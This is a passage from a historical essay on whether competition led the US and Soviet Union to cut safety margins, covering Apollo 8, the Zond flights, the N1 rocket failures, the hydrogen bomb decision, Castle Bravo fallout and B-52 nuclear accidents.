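| Main findings made public | April 1967 | June 1989 |

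On 1 February 1967, five days after the Apollo 1 fire, NASA's Houston centre restricted tests that used concentrated oxygen, according to Apollo Explorer. Only the centre's director could grant exceptions for urgent schedules. Engineers later replaced much of the flammable material in the cabin, designed a hatch that opened outwards in seconds and added nitrogen to the cabin air on the launch pad. NASA (1968) describes a wider review of the whole programme and its management.

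Neither country's inquiry was independent. Most members of the American board worked for NASA, as Apollo Explorer notes, and reporters doubted that the full story would come out. The board still published severe criticism of NASA, and Congress held hearings. Ustinov led the Soviet commission, and Mishin sat on it.

The Soviet commission recommended a larger, cone-shaped parachute container with polished walls, a separate release for the braking parachute, and photographs of each stage of packing. The parachute system's designer lost his job, although he may have had nothing to do with the fault. The commission's known recommendations do not address holiday deadlines or the votes that overruled the objectors. Even so, the Soviet Union became more cautious about testing while it was still behind, flying six uncrewed Soyuz spacecraft before sending up another cosmonaut.

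## Apollo 8, Zond and the N1 moon rocket, 1968–1969

By the summer of 1968 the United States was clearly ahead in the race to land people on the Moon. Its moon rocket, the Saturn V, had flown twice, while the Soviet equivalent, the N1, had not flown at all. But the Soviet Union also had a project to send two cosmonauts around the Moon without landing, and it could still win that smaller race. In December NASA sent three astronauts to the Moon on Apollo 8, only the second Apollo flight with a crew. The decision is a good test of whether a leader takes more risk when its rival gets close.

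### Looping and orbiting

The simplest way to take people to the Moon is to loop around it. A rocket puts the spacecraft on a path that passes behind the Moon, whose gravity bends the path back towards the Earth. The crew may need small course corrections, but they can get home without a large engine firing near the Moon.

A spacecraft has to fire its main engine behind the Moon to slow down into orbit, and fire it again to leave. If the second firing fails, the crew cannot come home. But orbiting gives them time to practise navigation and study landing sites. Apollo 8 was due to spend about 20 hours in orbit.

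Apollo 8 also had no lunar module, the two-person lander that later crews took. The lander had its own engines, oxygen and batteries, so it could serve as a lifeboat. After an explosion crippled Apollo 13 on its way to the Moon in April 1970, the crew survived by sheltering in the lunar module and using its engine, but the same explosion on Apollo 8 would have killed the crew.

The Soviet L1 spacecraft could only loop around the Moon. It was a Soyuz without the front living compartment, which designers had removed because the Proton rocket could not send a complete Soyuz to the Moon. It had no reserve parachute. The Soviet press called its test flights Zond.

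### From August to November 1968

NASA planned to reach the Moon in lettered steps. Step C, Apollo 7, would test the main Apollo spacecraft in Earth orbit, and the next flight would add the lunar module. But the lunar module that reached Florida in June 1968 had so many faults that it could not fly before early 1969. This left George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft from Houston, with a finished spacecraft and a Saturn V but no lunar module to test. Another Earth-orbit flight without one would have taught NASA little beyond what it would learn from Apollo 7.

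The Saturn V also had problems. Its first flight, in November 1967, went very well. On the second, Apollo 6 in April 1968, the first stage shook lengthwise, an effect known as pogo, and small propellant lines broke in the upper stages. The third stage then failed to restart in orbit, which it would have to do to send a crew to the Moon. Engineers corrected the faults and tested the repairs on the ground. Apollo 7 used a smaller rocket, so the repairs would first be tested in flight on Apollo 8, with a crew aboard.

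Low and Christopher Kraft, who ran flight operations, had wanted an early flight to lunar orbit since late 1967. On 7 August 1968 Low asked Kraft whether Apollo 8 could fly there without a lander. By the evening of 9 August Low had won over the heads of the centres in Houston, Alabama and Florida, according to *The Apollo Spacecraft*, NASA's chronology of the programme. Kraft insisted on orbit because a loop around the Moon would do much less to prepare for a landing. The group kept the plan secret under the name "Sam's Budget Exercise".

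On 14 August 1968, NASA managers presented the plan to send Apollo 8 to the Moon to Thomas Paine, the agency's deputy administrator. He tested them by arguing against it, reminding them that they had recently been unsure whether to put a crew on the third Saturn V at all. Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo* records their answers. Von Braun said that once they had decided to put a crew on the rocket, it did not matter how far they went. Deke Slayton, who managed the astronauts, called the flight the only chance of reaching the Moon before the end of 1969. Robert Gilruth, the head of the Houston centre, thought it the least risky of all the Apollo plans, and nobody at the meeting opposed it.

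Their superiors were less keen. Webb, who was at a conference in Vienna, was shocked by the idea of a lunar flight. Two days later he allowed preparations to go ahead, on condition that nobody approved the flight until Apollo 7 had succeeded. NASA told the public either that Apollo 8 would fly in Earth orbit or that the agency was still studying the mission.

Apollo 7 flew for 11 days in October and went better than Low had expected. On 10 November NASA asked the heads of its main contractors for their views on the next flight. Walter Burke of McDonnell Douglas preferred a loop around the Moon because astronauts had flown the spacecraft only once. William Bergen of North American, which built the spacecraft, agreed that lunar orbit was riskier but said that repeating Apollo 7 would be a risk with no gain. Most of the others favoured orbit. Paine, by then acting administrator, approved the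 flight the next day.

### What could go wrong

Phillips, the programme director, set out the case for and against the flight in *Apollo 8 Mission Selection* (1968). He acknowledged that one crewed flight might not have revealed every weakness in the spacecraft. An emergency near the Moon would also require the backup systems to work for three days, far longer than one in Earth orbit would. He was most concerned about the main engine, which had to fire for the crew to leave lunar orbit. The other systems that kept the crew alive had backups, but the engine's injector and thrust chamber did not.

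NASA had good evidence that the engine was reliable. Apollo Explorer reports that four of 3,200 firings across all versions of the engine had failed, and that a complete system of the current version had never failed to fire. Leaving the lander behind also made the spacecraft lighter, and Phillips expected the crew to return with about 28% of the main engine's fuel and 36% of the oxygen unused.

The flight plan also gave the crew several chances to stop:

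- If checks in Earth orbit went badly, they would stay there.
- If some faults appeared on the way to the Moon, they could return early.
- If the spacecraft failed its checks near the Moon, they would skip the braking burn and loop home.

The last option was possible because the rocket would put the crew on a free-return path, as NASA's Houston newspaper explained the day before launch. They would also enter their final orbit in two burns instead of one. Mission planner Howard Tindall had argued for this because he worried about "the many things we will not have thought about". Kraft chose a daylight launch so that rescuers could find the capsule if the rocket failed early.

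These precautions reduced the danger but could not replace a test flight. In 1961, when the United States was behind, von Braun had refused to put an astronaut on a Redstone until it had flown once more without a crew. In 1968, when the country was ahead, he agreed to put three men on the next Saturn V after a flight with serious faults. He therefore demanded less proof in flight when his country was ahead, the opposite of what we would expect if falling behind makes an organisation careless. The two decisions are not fully comparable, because another Saturn V test flight would have cost far more than a Redstone test and his engineers had tested the new repairs extensively.

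### What the CIA told NASA

Frank Borman, who commanded Apollo 8, wrote in his 1988 memoir that Slayton called him to Houston in August 1968 and said the CIA had just learned that the Soviet Union planned to fly around the Moon before the end of the year. Borman claimed that this news led NASA to speed up its plans, and NASA's history of the Soviet programme repeats his claim.

The historian Dwayne Day doubts Borman's account. In The Space Review's *The Moon in the crosshairs (part 3)*, he points out that Borman was not among those who made the decision and was writing 20 years later. Slayton's memoir covers the decision in a page and a half without mentioning the Russians. Borman also wrote that Zond 5 went into lunar orbit, but it only looped around the Moon.

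Stronger evidence comes from a CIA memo of October 1968, quoted in Day's *Spooky Apollo* (The Space Review, 2018). Carl Duckett, the agency's head of science and technology, wrote that intelligence his analysts had given NASA had made an Apollo 8 flight around the Moon likely. The analysts were briefing senior NASA officials almost daily, so the officials certainly knew about the Soviet project. But Duckett was listing his own staff's achievements, so he had a reason to exaggerate their influence.

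The only declassified estimate from before the decision was not very alarming. In April 1968 the CIA thought a Soviet crew was unlikely to fly around the Moon before the second half of the year, and more likely to do so in 1969. Its satellites could photograph objects about 30 cm across, but Soviet engineers did most of their work indoors and left rockets on the pad only briefly. Day thinks the agency could not have known much about a particular flight until shortly before it happened. The CIA may have learned something new in June or July, but nobody has found a record of exactly what it told NASA.

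Low's detailed notes and NASA's official records explain the decision without mentioning Soviet plans. Secrecy might be why they omit intelligence, but Low could have cited newspaper reports about Zond. Phillips did not mention the Soviet Union in his memo either, though he wrote that success would be "a significant new international achievement". Day again concluded in *Artemis 2, Apollo 8, and the problem with history* (The Space Review, 2026) that the Apollo schedule had driven the decision.

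Some NASA publications give the rivalry more weight. *50 Years Ago* (2018) says intelligence about a possible Soviet flight complicated Low's problem, and two Zond flights added to the pressure that autumn. The Soviet Union first took a full-size N1 mock-up to the launch pad in November 1967. Another NASA article says tests with the mock-up significantly affected important Apollo decisions, but Low's notes do not support this for Apollo 8.

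Day's explanation fits the dates better. Low made his proposal after the lander fell behind schedule and before Zond 5 flew. Zond 5 may have made the final approval in November easier, but Webb's condition concerned only Apollo 7. The Soviet Union did help cause the risk, but mainly because competition with it had led the Americans, seven years earlier, to promise a landing by the end of the decade. Apollo 8 therefore only weakly supports the claim that leaders cut safety in response to what a laggard does.

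The deadline was also less tight than the managers feared. Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, with more than five months to spare, so NASA might have had time for another test. But in August 1968, Low and his colleagues could not have counted on every later flight succeeding.

### Zond 5 and Zond 6

The Soviets planned to send four L1 spacecraft around the Moon without a crew before sending any cosmonaut. Of the first four attempts, which began in late 1967, three failed completely. The other, Zond 4, travelled far into space but was lost on its return.

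Zond 5 took off on 15 September 1968 with two tortoises on board and became the first spacecraft to loop around the Moon and return to Earth. On the way, residue from the heated interior coating clouded its star sensor. An Earth sensor failed because of a mistake in the preparation documents, and the system for steering the capsule through the atmosphere switched itself off. Controllers spent about 20 hours correcting the spacecraft's course with small thrusters. It came down at night in the Indian Ocean instead of in the Soviet Union. The capsule had no light beacon, and budget officials had halved the money for the recovery service there. A ship found the capsule after several hours, with both tortoises alive.

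Encouraged by Zond 5, Mishin planned two more uncrewed flights in November and December and a crewed one in January 1969. Zond 6 took off on 10 November, the day NASA's contractors gave their views on Apollo 8. It looped around the Moon and made the steered re-entry that Zond 5 had failed to make. But a rubber seal had failed and let out most of the cabin air, which would have killed a crew. The loss of pressure also made the altimeter malfunction and cut the parachute loose more than 5 km above the ground. The capsule crashed into the steppe about 16 km from where it had taken off, but Soviet officials announced that the flight had been a success.

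Cosmonauts could have launched for the Moon around 8–10 December, almost two weeks before Apollo 8, but General Kamanin's diary contains no plan for them to do so. He wrote on 26 November that, although two spacecraft had flown around the Moon, "we still don't think it is possible to send people on that route". Western newspapers nevertheless expected an attempt, and some later reported that a crew had been waiting on the pad.

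Vitaly Sevastyanov, one of the cosmonauts in training, recalled that they wrote to the Politburo, the Party's highest committee, asking to fly in December and arguing that a crew would make the flight safer. He said they also went to the launch site without permission. Siddiqi thinks the story is probably apocryphal, because Kamanin's diary puts him in Moscow on 8 December, busy with minor paperwork. If they did make this argument, it was the same one Soyuz designers had used before Komarov's flight, and it was no better in 1968. A crew might have coped with a faulty sensor but could not have survived the leak on Zond 6.

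The spacecraft meant for December took off without a crew on 20 January 1969. An engine in the Proton's second stage stopped 25 seconds early, and the escape system pulled the capsule away. If the same fault had occurred in December, the cosmonauts would probably have landed near the Mongolian border, and the Soviet Union would still have trailed the United States.

### How much did Soyuz 1 matter?

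Komarov's death in 1967 had made Soviet leaders more cautious, and the clearest evidence comes from the Earth-orbiting Soyuz. In April 1968 two uncrewed Soyuz docked automatically and landed safely. Mishin, Kamanin and the cosmonauts then favoured flying a crew that summer, but Ustinov had already demanded another uncrewed flight whatever the result. In June he overruled the chief designers, and the uncrewed test flew successfully at the end of August. By Siddiqi's account, this delayed the Soviet programme by two months at a critical time.

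Ustinov was right that the spacecraft still had faults, since its backup parachute and escape system had often failed in tests. Fear of blame mattered too. Kamanin complained in his diary that Mishin was hedging about a crewed flight, whereas Korolev would have taken responsibility for one, but Kamanin added that he would not propose one himself. A year earlier, Ustinov had reportedly wanted Soyuz 1 to fly in time for a political meeting. Now he worried about flying too soon, even though his country was still behind and could lose the race by waiting.

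The Soyuz 1 accident only partly explains the caution over Zond. The original plan already required four uncrewed flights, so the accident may only have made officials less willing to waive that requirement. The L1, the spacecraft used for the Zond missions, also had a poor record. Of six attempts up to November 1968, only Zond 5 brought living passengers safely back from deep space. Managers might have hesitated to put a crew on it even if they had never lost a cosmonaut.

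This is roughly what Stafford and colleagues' model predicts for a trailing side whose hardware would probably fail. Soviet officials also did not expect to lose so soon. In March 1968 most of them thought the United States would miss its deadline, because they judged American prospects by their own record of failures. Kamanin hoped that liquid hydrogen, the fuel in the Saturn V's upper stages, might hold the Americans back as pure oxygen had in 1967.

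Apollo 8 took off on 21 December 1968, circled the Moon ten times and returned safely on 27 December. Flying around the Moon would now bring the Soviet Union little prestige, and in March 1969 its leaders indefinitely postponed their own crewed flight around it. They responded to Apollo 8 by speeding up work on a robot that would bring back lunar soil. They also continued with the N1, taking risks with the rocket that they would not take with cosmonauts.

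### Testing a moon rocket

Engineers had traditionally tested large rockets in steps, adding live upper stages only after the first stage had flown well. In 1963 George Mueller, who ran NASA's crewed spaceflight programme, ordered the Saturn V team to fly all three stages live on the first launch. This *all-up* testing needed fewer rockets and less time, but an early failure would waste the whole vehicle. NASA reduced that risk by firing complete stages on the ground before they flew.

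The N1 also flew with live upper stages from its first launch. Its first stage had 30 engines, compared with five on the Saturn V, and engineers tested them separately but never fired them all together on the ground. Zak notes that a test station near Zagorsk could fire the engines for the second, third and fourth stages. The N1 team therefore took the same shortcut as NASA, but without the ground tests that had made it reasonable.

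On 9 January 1969 the commander of the launch site, Major General Aleksandr Kurushin, refused to approve the N1's first launch because of defects in the rocket and the ground equipment. Mishin and other members of the State Commission pressed him until he agreed to correct the defects by the launch date. The N1 took off on 21 February. At ignition, a control system meant to shut down faulty engines switched off two healthy ones. Vibration broke a small pipe after about six seconds, and another pipe burst at 23 seconds. Leaking propellant caught fire, the flames damaged the control system's wiring, and at 69 seconds the system shut down every engine. The rocket crashed about 50 km away.

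A full ground firing would probably have exposed these faults, because they all appeared within 70 seconds. Investigators concluded that the control system had not passed its acoustic tests and that the lack of combined ground testing was the main problem. The space industry's leading research institute proposed that engineers monitor test burns of the engines and stages before assembling the next rocket. According to Siddiqi, managers rejected the idea for lack of time and resources. Engineers moved some equipment and made other small changes. One participant recalled that Ustinov wanted the next launch sooner and that there was no time for many of the proposed improvements.

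The second N1 took off late on 3 July, less than two weeks before Apollo 11. It rose about 200 metres, lost its engines and fell back onto the pad. The explosion was equivalent to about 250 tons of TNT and broke large windows 40 km away. Investigators suspected that a loose object had entered an engine's oxygen pump. A ground firing might not have revealed such an object in this rocket, but it would have shown how the control system responded to a damaged engine.

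Nobody was hurt. Officers had led the launch crews away from the pad, and most observers watched from at least 6 km away. By contrast, in 1960 Marshal Nedelin had sat beside a fuelled missile at the same test range. The N1's managers skipped important tests, but they kept people at a safe distance, which probably saved many lives. Two more N1s failed, in 1971 and 1972, and no N1 ever reached orbit.

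### Money, time and rival designers

Smithsonian Magazine lists the late start first among the broad reasons for the Soviet defeat. The government approved a landing programme only in 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech. This helps explain why the N1 was not ready in 1967 and why its managers were so rushed in 1969. It cannot fully explain the lack of a test stand, because the first launch came almost five years after approval.

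Lack of money is a more direct explanation for the weak testing. A test stand for the whole first stage would have had to withstand about 4,600 tonnes of thrust. But the Soviet Union also allocated its money badly. At a meeting in January 1969, Chertok said that the country had fewer resources than the Americans and used them less rationally.

Rivalry between design bureaus caused much of the waste. Vladimir Chelomey, whose bureau built the Proton, originally had his own spacecraft for flying around the Moon. In August 1965 Korolev asked the government to stop Chelomey's lunar work and use the N1's components for both the flight around the Moon and the landing. Officials cancelled Chelomey's spacecraft but kept his rocket. Korolev's bureau then had to build the L1 as well as the landing craft. Two years later, with the N1 already late, the government asked Chelomey to design another rocket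 and lander.

Personal loyalties also mattered. Korolev gave the L1's guidance system to his old ally Nikolai Pilyugin, although his own engineers warned that Pilyugin's heavier design would delay the project by two or three years. Valentin Glushko, the country's leading rocket-engine designer, had sided with Chelomey, and Korolev turned to Nikolai Kuznetsov, an aircraft-engine designer, for the N1's engines.

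By January 1968 two of Mishin's deputies were calling the L1 a needless burden. Mishin complained that a military missile was taking up much of his bureau's capacity, but the minister refused to remove the project. These other projects took time and money that the N1 team could have spent on tests. The pressure to beat Apollo 11 then made it harder to stop after the first failure. The N1 therefore supports the claim that a trailing side cuts safety margins, but its managers would have had much less need to cut them if they had run a single lunar programme.

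### The last weeks of the race

On 13 July 1969 the Soviet Union launched Luna 15 to collect lunar soil before the Americans could. Its designer had removed a backup radio transmitter because the part that would return to Earth was slightly too heavy. Luna 15 crashed on the Moon on 21 July, the day after Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed.

American intelligence followed the N1 mainly through overhead photographs. In June 1969 the CIA estimated that a Soviet moon landing was unlikely before 1972, so NASA's leaders had little reason to think that cosmonauts could beat Apollo 11. The CIA apparently missed the N1's launch in February, though a satellite photographed the ruined pad in August. NASA knew too little about how the Soviets tested the N1 to copy their methods.

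Soviet officials soon claimed that their country had never been racing to put people on the Moon. They hid the N1 so well that in 1974 the American newscaster Walter Cronkite said "the Russians were never in the race at all" (Siddiqi 2014, *Fighting Each Other*).

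## American nuclear weapons and bomber alerts while the United States led

While a failed Moon rocket mostly harmed the country that launched it, an accidental nuclear explosion could also have killed people in other countries or started a war that destroyed both sides. The United States led in nuclear arms throughout the 1950s and most of the 1960s, but the Soviet Union was gaining. It tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, a partial hydrogen bomb in 1953 and an intercontinental missile in 1957. If a leader takes more risk as its rival catches up, American precautions should have weakened after these tests.

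### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy nuclei. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to make light nuclei fuse, and designers can make it more powerful by adding fuel. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, politicians and scientists, including Edward Teller, called for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, for their opinion.

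All eight advisers who attended the October 1949 meeting opposed the hydrogen bomb programme. They objected that the bomb's power had no limit and that using it would mean killing vast numbers of civilians, not that the programme would fail. The report of the General Advisory Committee (1949) gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years. Six advisers wanted the United States to renounce the bomb unconditionally. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to make the same pledge.

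The advisers thought the United States could safely hold back on the hydrogen bomb because it was ahead. Even if the Soviet Union built one, they argued, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs, and they recommended making more. Supporters of the hydrogen bomb replied that the Soviet Union would build one sooner or later. York (1975), in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, describes their view that restraint would at best make the United States a second-class power and at worst amount to surrender.

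President Truman sided with the supporters and announced on 31 January 1950 that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* quotes his complaint that the military was "blitzing" him into it, but concludes that he had little doubt about the decision. Fear of coming second persisted, and in a later Pentagon memorandum published by the Office of the Historian, the writer said it would be "disastrous" if the Russians were first to have about a hundred deliverable hydrogen bombs.

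The Soviet atomic test clearly prompted Truman's decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, so the decision is good evidence that a leader will accept more danger when a rival gains. But Truman gave up a chance to avoid a dangerous technology altogether, which is different from skipping a test or removing a safeguard.

Whether restraint would have worked is uncertain. Scientific American's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the magazine's summary of York's article, judges the advisers' opposition "basically correct". But Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. Soviet scientists had begun work on a hydrogen bomb by 1950, which makes it less likely that an American example would have stopped them, though the advisers' argument about retaliation did not depend on Soviet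 restraint.

In early 1951 Teller and Stanislaw Ulam devised the design that made the American hydrogen bomb practical. Chadwick (2026) notes in *The spark of the Super* that the design gave the United States only an initial advantage, because Soviet scientists soon made comparable progress independently.

### Castle Bravo

The first full-scale American hydrogen device, known as Mike, exploded in November 1952 with a force of 10.4 megatons. It weighed about 36 tonnes and needed refrigeration, so no aircraft could have delivered it as a bomb. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a device of about half a megaton that a bomber could carry. The United States was far ahead in explosive power but seemed behind in usable weapons.

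According to Kunkle and Ristvet's *Castle Bravo* (2013), the American government responded by setting up an Emergency Capability Program to produce a deliverable weapon as early as possible. Operation Castle, a planned series of experiments in the Pacific, became a search for designs that could quickly go into production.

Bravo, the first Castle test, took place at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, scientists had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons. The yield was 15 megatons, the largest of any American test.

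Many histories attribute the error to the lithium in Bravo's fuel, which contained two forms, lithium-6 and lithium-7. When lithium-6 absorbs a neutron, it produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. In the usual account, the designers treated lithium-7 as inert and did not realise that fast neutrons would make it produce tritium too.

This explanation is probably wrong. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, confirm that scientists knew little about lithium-7 at the time. A paper published on the day of the test put one route by which it makes tritium at about a seventh of the modern figure for the whole process. But when Los Alamos scientists recalculated the explosion with modern computer codes, they found that lithium-7 added little to the yield. The rival weapons laboratory at Livermore independently got similar results.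 Bates and Chadwick suggest that the designers may have misjudged how materials behave under extreme pressure, but think the cause may never be known.

The yield was also less of a surprise than most accounts imply. On 18 February the designers sent the test's scientific leaders an upper limit, and the actual yield of 15 megatons fell within it. The task force's policy was to base precautions for people on the maximum yield and precautions for equipment on the most likely one. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, set safe distances for aircraft using an even higher yield. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at a Pentagon agency, so both had some reason to defend the planners, but they cite messages sent before the explosion.

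### Why the fallout reached inhabited islands

Radioactive dust began falling on Rongelap Atoll, about 180 km east of Bikini, within five hours of the Bravo test. The National Security Archive (2014) reports that the United States evacuated 236 islanders and 28 American servicemen. Kunkle and Ristvet estimate that about 665 island residents received excessive doses of radiation. The fallout also sickened the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, one of whom died. In 2010, National Cancer Institute experts quoted by the Nuclear Museum projected that fallout from American tests might cause 55% of all cancers among the people who had lived on Rongelap, almost entirely because of Bravo.

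The higher yield worsened the contamination but did not cause it. According to Kunkle and Ristvet, a bomb of the expected size would still have contaminated Rongelap, because the planners misunderstood how the mushroom cloud would behave. They expected most of the debris to enter the stratosphere, which begins about 18 km up in the tropics, and to stay there while its radioactivity faded. They assumed debris falling at the usual rate of about 1.5 km an hour would take at least 12 hours to reach the ground. They also treated the source of the dangerous fallout as a column about 24 km wide.

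Bravo's cloud instead spread to about 160 km across. The explosion had lifted ten million tons of pulverised coral into it, and many of the particles were large enough to fall quickly. They landed over a much wider area than the planners had allowed for.

The misunderstanding came partly from the Mike test. Monitors could account for only about 5% of its debris, and many experts concluded that the rest had stayed high in the atmosphere, where it was harmless. Failing to find the debris was weak evidence that it was harmless. The planners added some precautions for Bravo, such as predicting fallout for 12 hours instead of the usual six, but they kept the wrong model of the cloud.

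Officials also gave up a more useful precaution, which was to evacuate nearby islanders before a test. Before the Mike test, the task force had moved the people of Ujelang, the nearest inhabited atoll, onto a ship. For Castle, officials decided to make every effort to avoid evacuations because they considered the earlier fears unrealistic and the armed services had less money. Moving the people of Rongelap beforehand would have prevented their exposure to fallout, though not that of the fishermen.

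An explosion high in the air would have produced far less fallout. Planners considered dropping some of the Castle devices from aircraft, but the drops would not have been accurate enough for the measurements they wanted. Bravo needed so many instruments that it had to be placed on an artificial island on the reef. Crews exploded four of the other five devices on barges to reduce local fallout.

Ignorance therefore better explains both the yield and the fallout, though haste and cost made the ignorance more dangerous. The programme moved from Mike to a series of multi-megaton explosions in 16 months without finding out where Mike's debris had gone. Competition with the Soviet Union helps explain that pace, but not why the planners left people on Rongelap, since a temporary evacuation would have taken little time. The scientists also had some regard for danger, since they cancelled two other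 Castle tests when earlier results made them unnecessary, even though one device was already assembled at the site.

### The missile gap

The R-7 and Sputnik had convinced many Americans that their country was behind in missiles, and in November 1957 the Gaither committee, a panel advising President Eisenhower, warned of a coming missile gap. In 1958 Daniel Ellsberg was an analyst at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force. The essay *Are you really in a race?* quotes his recollections of seeing secret estimates that year that the Soviet Union would almost certainly have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, and thousands later in the decade.

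By late 1961 American intelligence had identified only four operational Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles, all at a single site, while the United States had about forty. Khrushchev had been bluffing about Soviet missile production, and American officials had wrongly assumed that he was building as many missiles as he could.

The United States acted as if it were behind while it led by about ten to one. Its perceived position depended on whether its bombers could survive an attack as well as on missile counts. American bombers carried most of the country's nuclear weapons and stood on a limited number of airfields. If a few hundred Soviet missiles could destroy them before they took off, a large lead in bombers would not protect the country. Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed, partly because of secret reconnaissance flights, but he could not publish the evidence without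 exposing them.

The Air Force also benefited from the fear, because it operated the bombers and most of the missiles that were supposed to close the gap. It had gained from an earlier "bomber gap" too. The same essay says the American bomber fleet grew to more than 2,500 aircraft between 1954 and 1957, in response to estimates of hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers. But in 1956 the Soviet Union had only 30 M-4s, its new jet bomber.

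The essay goes too far in suggesting that fear of a missile gap may have made intercontinental missiles arrive about five years earlier. Its timeline includes an American test launch in June 1957, before the first successful Soviet flight. The fear more plausibly affected how many missiles the United States built and how it kept its bombers ready.

### How airborne alert worked

The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bomber force, kept many B-52s on the ground with bombs loaded and crews close by. Commanders worried that even these might not escape a surprise attack, so in 1958 SAC began trials of *airborne alert*, which kept some armed bombers in the air at all times. The best-known version was Operation Chrome Dome.

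1. A B-52 took off from the United States carrying hydrogen bombs.
2. It flew a fixed route of about 24 hours over the Arctic, the North Atlantic or the Mediterranean, within reach of Soviet targets.
3. Tanker aircraft refuelled it on the way.
4. Unless the crew received a coded order to attack, they turned back.
5. Another bomber took over before the first one landed.

Flights increased sharply during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, SAC flew as many as 75 armed missions a day, and Khrushchev later wrote that about a fifth of its aircraft had been in the air around the clock.

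Airborne alert also depended on a change in the bombs. Early American designs kept the nuclear core apart from the explosives until the crew inserted it in flight, so a crash on take-off could not cause a nuclear explosion. By the end of the 1950s, newer weapons had their cores sealed inside. These weapons were quicker to use, but their safety depended on switches and on how the bomb was built.

Even very reliable aircraft will sometimes crash if they fly often enough. In the mid-1960s SAC typically flew about twelve armed flights a day, or more than 4,000 a year. If each flight had a one in 10,000 chance of crashing, SAC could expect to lose a bomber with its weapons about every two years.

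### Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule

| | Goldsboro, North Carolina | Palomares, Spain | Thule, Greenland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 24 January 1961 | 17 January 1966 | 21 January 1968 |
| Cause | Fuel leak and wing failure | Collision with a tanker | Fire in the cabin |
| Airmen killed | 3 of 8 | 7 of 11 | 1 of 7 |
| Hydrogen bombs on board | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Bombs whose conventional explosives went off | 0 | 2 | 4 |

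None of the ten bombs produced a nuclear explosion, but the Goldsboro accident came closest. As the B-52 broke up, the movement pulled out the same pins that a deliberate drop would have. One bomb then went through most of its normal arming steps and came down by parachute. A cockpit switch, which the crew had left on "safe", kept it from exploding. In 1969 Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for much of the weapons' electrical equipment, wrote that this one simple switch had prevented a catastrophe and that a short circuit could have defeated it. The other bomb hit a field at high speed. Searchers found its switch at "armed", but the damaged bomb had not completed the rest of the arming sequence.

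A different precaution worked at Palomares and Thule. To create the small atomic explosion that starts a hydrogen bomb, conventional explosives must go off at several points almost at once and squeeze the core evenly. If a fire or crash sets them off at one point, they blow the core apart. Designers had tested and adjusted their weapons so that a detonation at one point would release almost no nuclear energy, a property called *one-point safety*.

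One-point safety did not stop the explosives from scattering plutonium. After Palomares, American crews shipped about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and plants to the United States, and the navy took nearly three months to recover a bomb from the sea. The Black Vault reports that searchers at Thule could not account for the second stage of one weapon.

The contamination fell mainly on Spain and on Denmark, which governs Greenland. Both were allies or partners of the United States, and their people had little say in the risk.

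Engineers drew on these accidents to develop a new safety system during the 1970s. In this system, a strong switch keeps stray electricity away from the detonators and opens only to a special signal. A deliberately weak part fails early in a fire, disabling the weapon before the strong switch can be damaged. A bomb with these features would not have depended on a single low-voltage switch for its safety at Goldsboro.

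### Warnings and near-accidents

An accident could also have started a war without setting off a nuclear weapon. The political scientist Scott Sagan searched declassified military records for his study *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found many cases in which equipment meant to protect the country created a new danger.

The bomber that crashed near Thule was one of the B-52s that SAC kept over the base's large radar station, which watched for Soviet missiles. If communications failed, the crew was to report whether the station was still standing. Sagan pointed out that a crash into the base could have cut off contact with both the radar and the bomber, which might have looked like the start of an attack. A nuclear explosion would have made the false warning far more convincing. The planners had added the bomber as a backup and apparently overlooked this possibility.

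On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring rang the wrong alarm, and pilots of nuclear-armed fighters prepared to take off, believing war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida. They had been running a training tape of such an attack when a satellite came into view. Their superiors learned it was a false alarm when nothing exploded.

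Officers and operators prevented disaster in these cases, so Sagan's record is also evidence that people could correct mistakes. But he found that military organisations often hid near-accidents, played them down, or treated them as proof that the system worked, which gave commanders less chance to correct the underlying faults. This would have been a problem even without a close race, but the high alert during the crisis made each mistake more dangerous.

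### Who could order an attack

In the late 1950s Eisenhower gave some commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him. Stafford and colleagues, drawing on the journalist Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, describe his instructions for Europe, where a Soviet invasion might cut communications with Washington and commanders who waited for orders might lose. Eisenhower knew that a lower-ranking officer might do "something foolish" and start a war by mistake.

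With this arrangement, the United States deliberately traded safety for military performance while it led. Stafford and colleagues add that Eisenhower kept the arrangement secret from the Soviet Union, so he cannot have meant it as a deterrent. It could only help the United States fight a war that had already begun. Commanders might have faced worse pressure without instructions, but clear instructions did not have to include permission to fire.

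After novels and films about accidental nuclear war appeared in the early 1960s, the Air Force made a documentary to show that the president had firm control over its bombers. It never used the film publicly, for reasons that remain unclear. Burr (2010) edited the film's first online release in *The Air Force versus Hollywood*.

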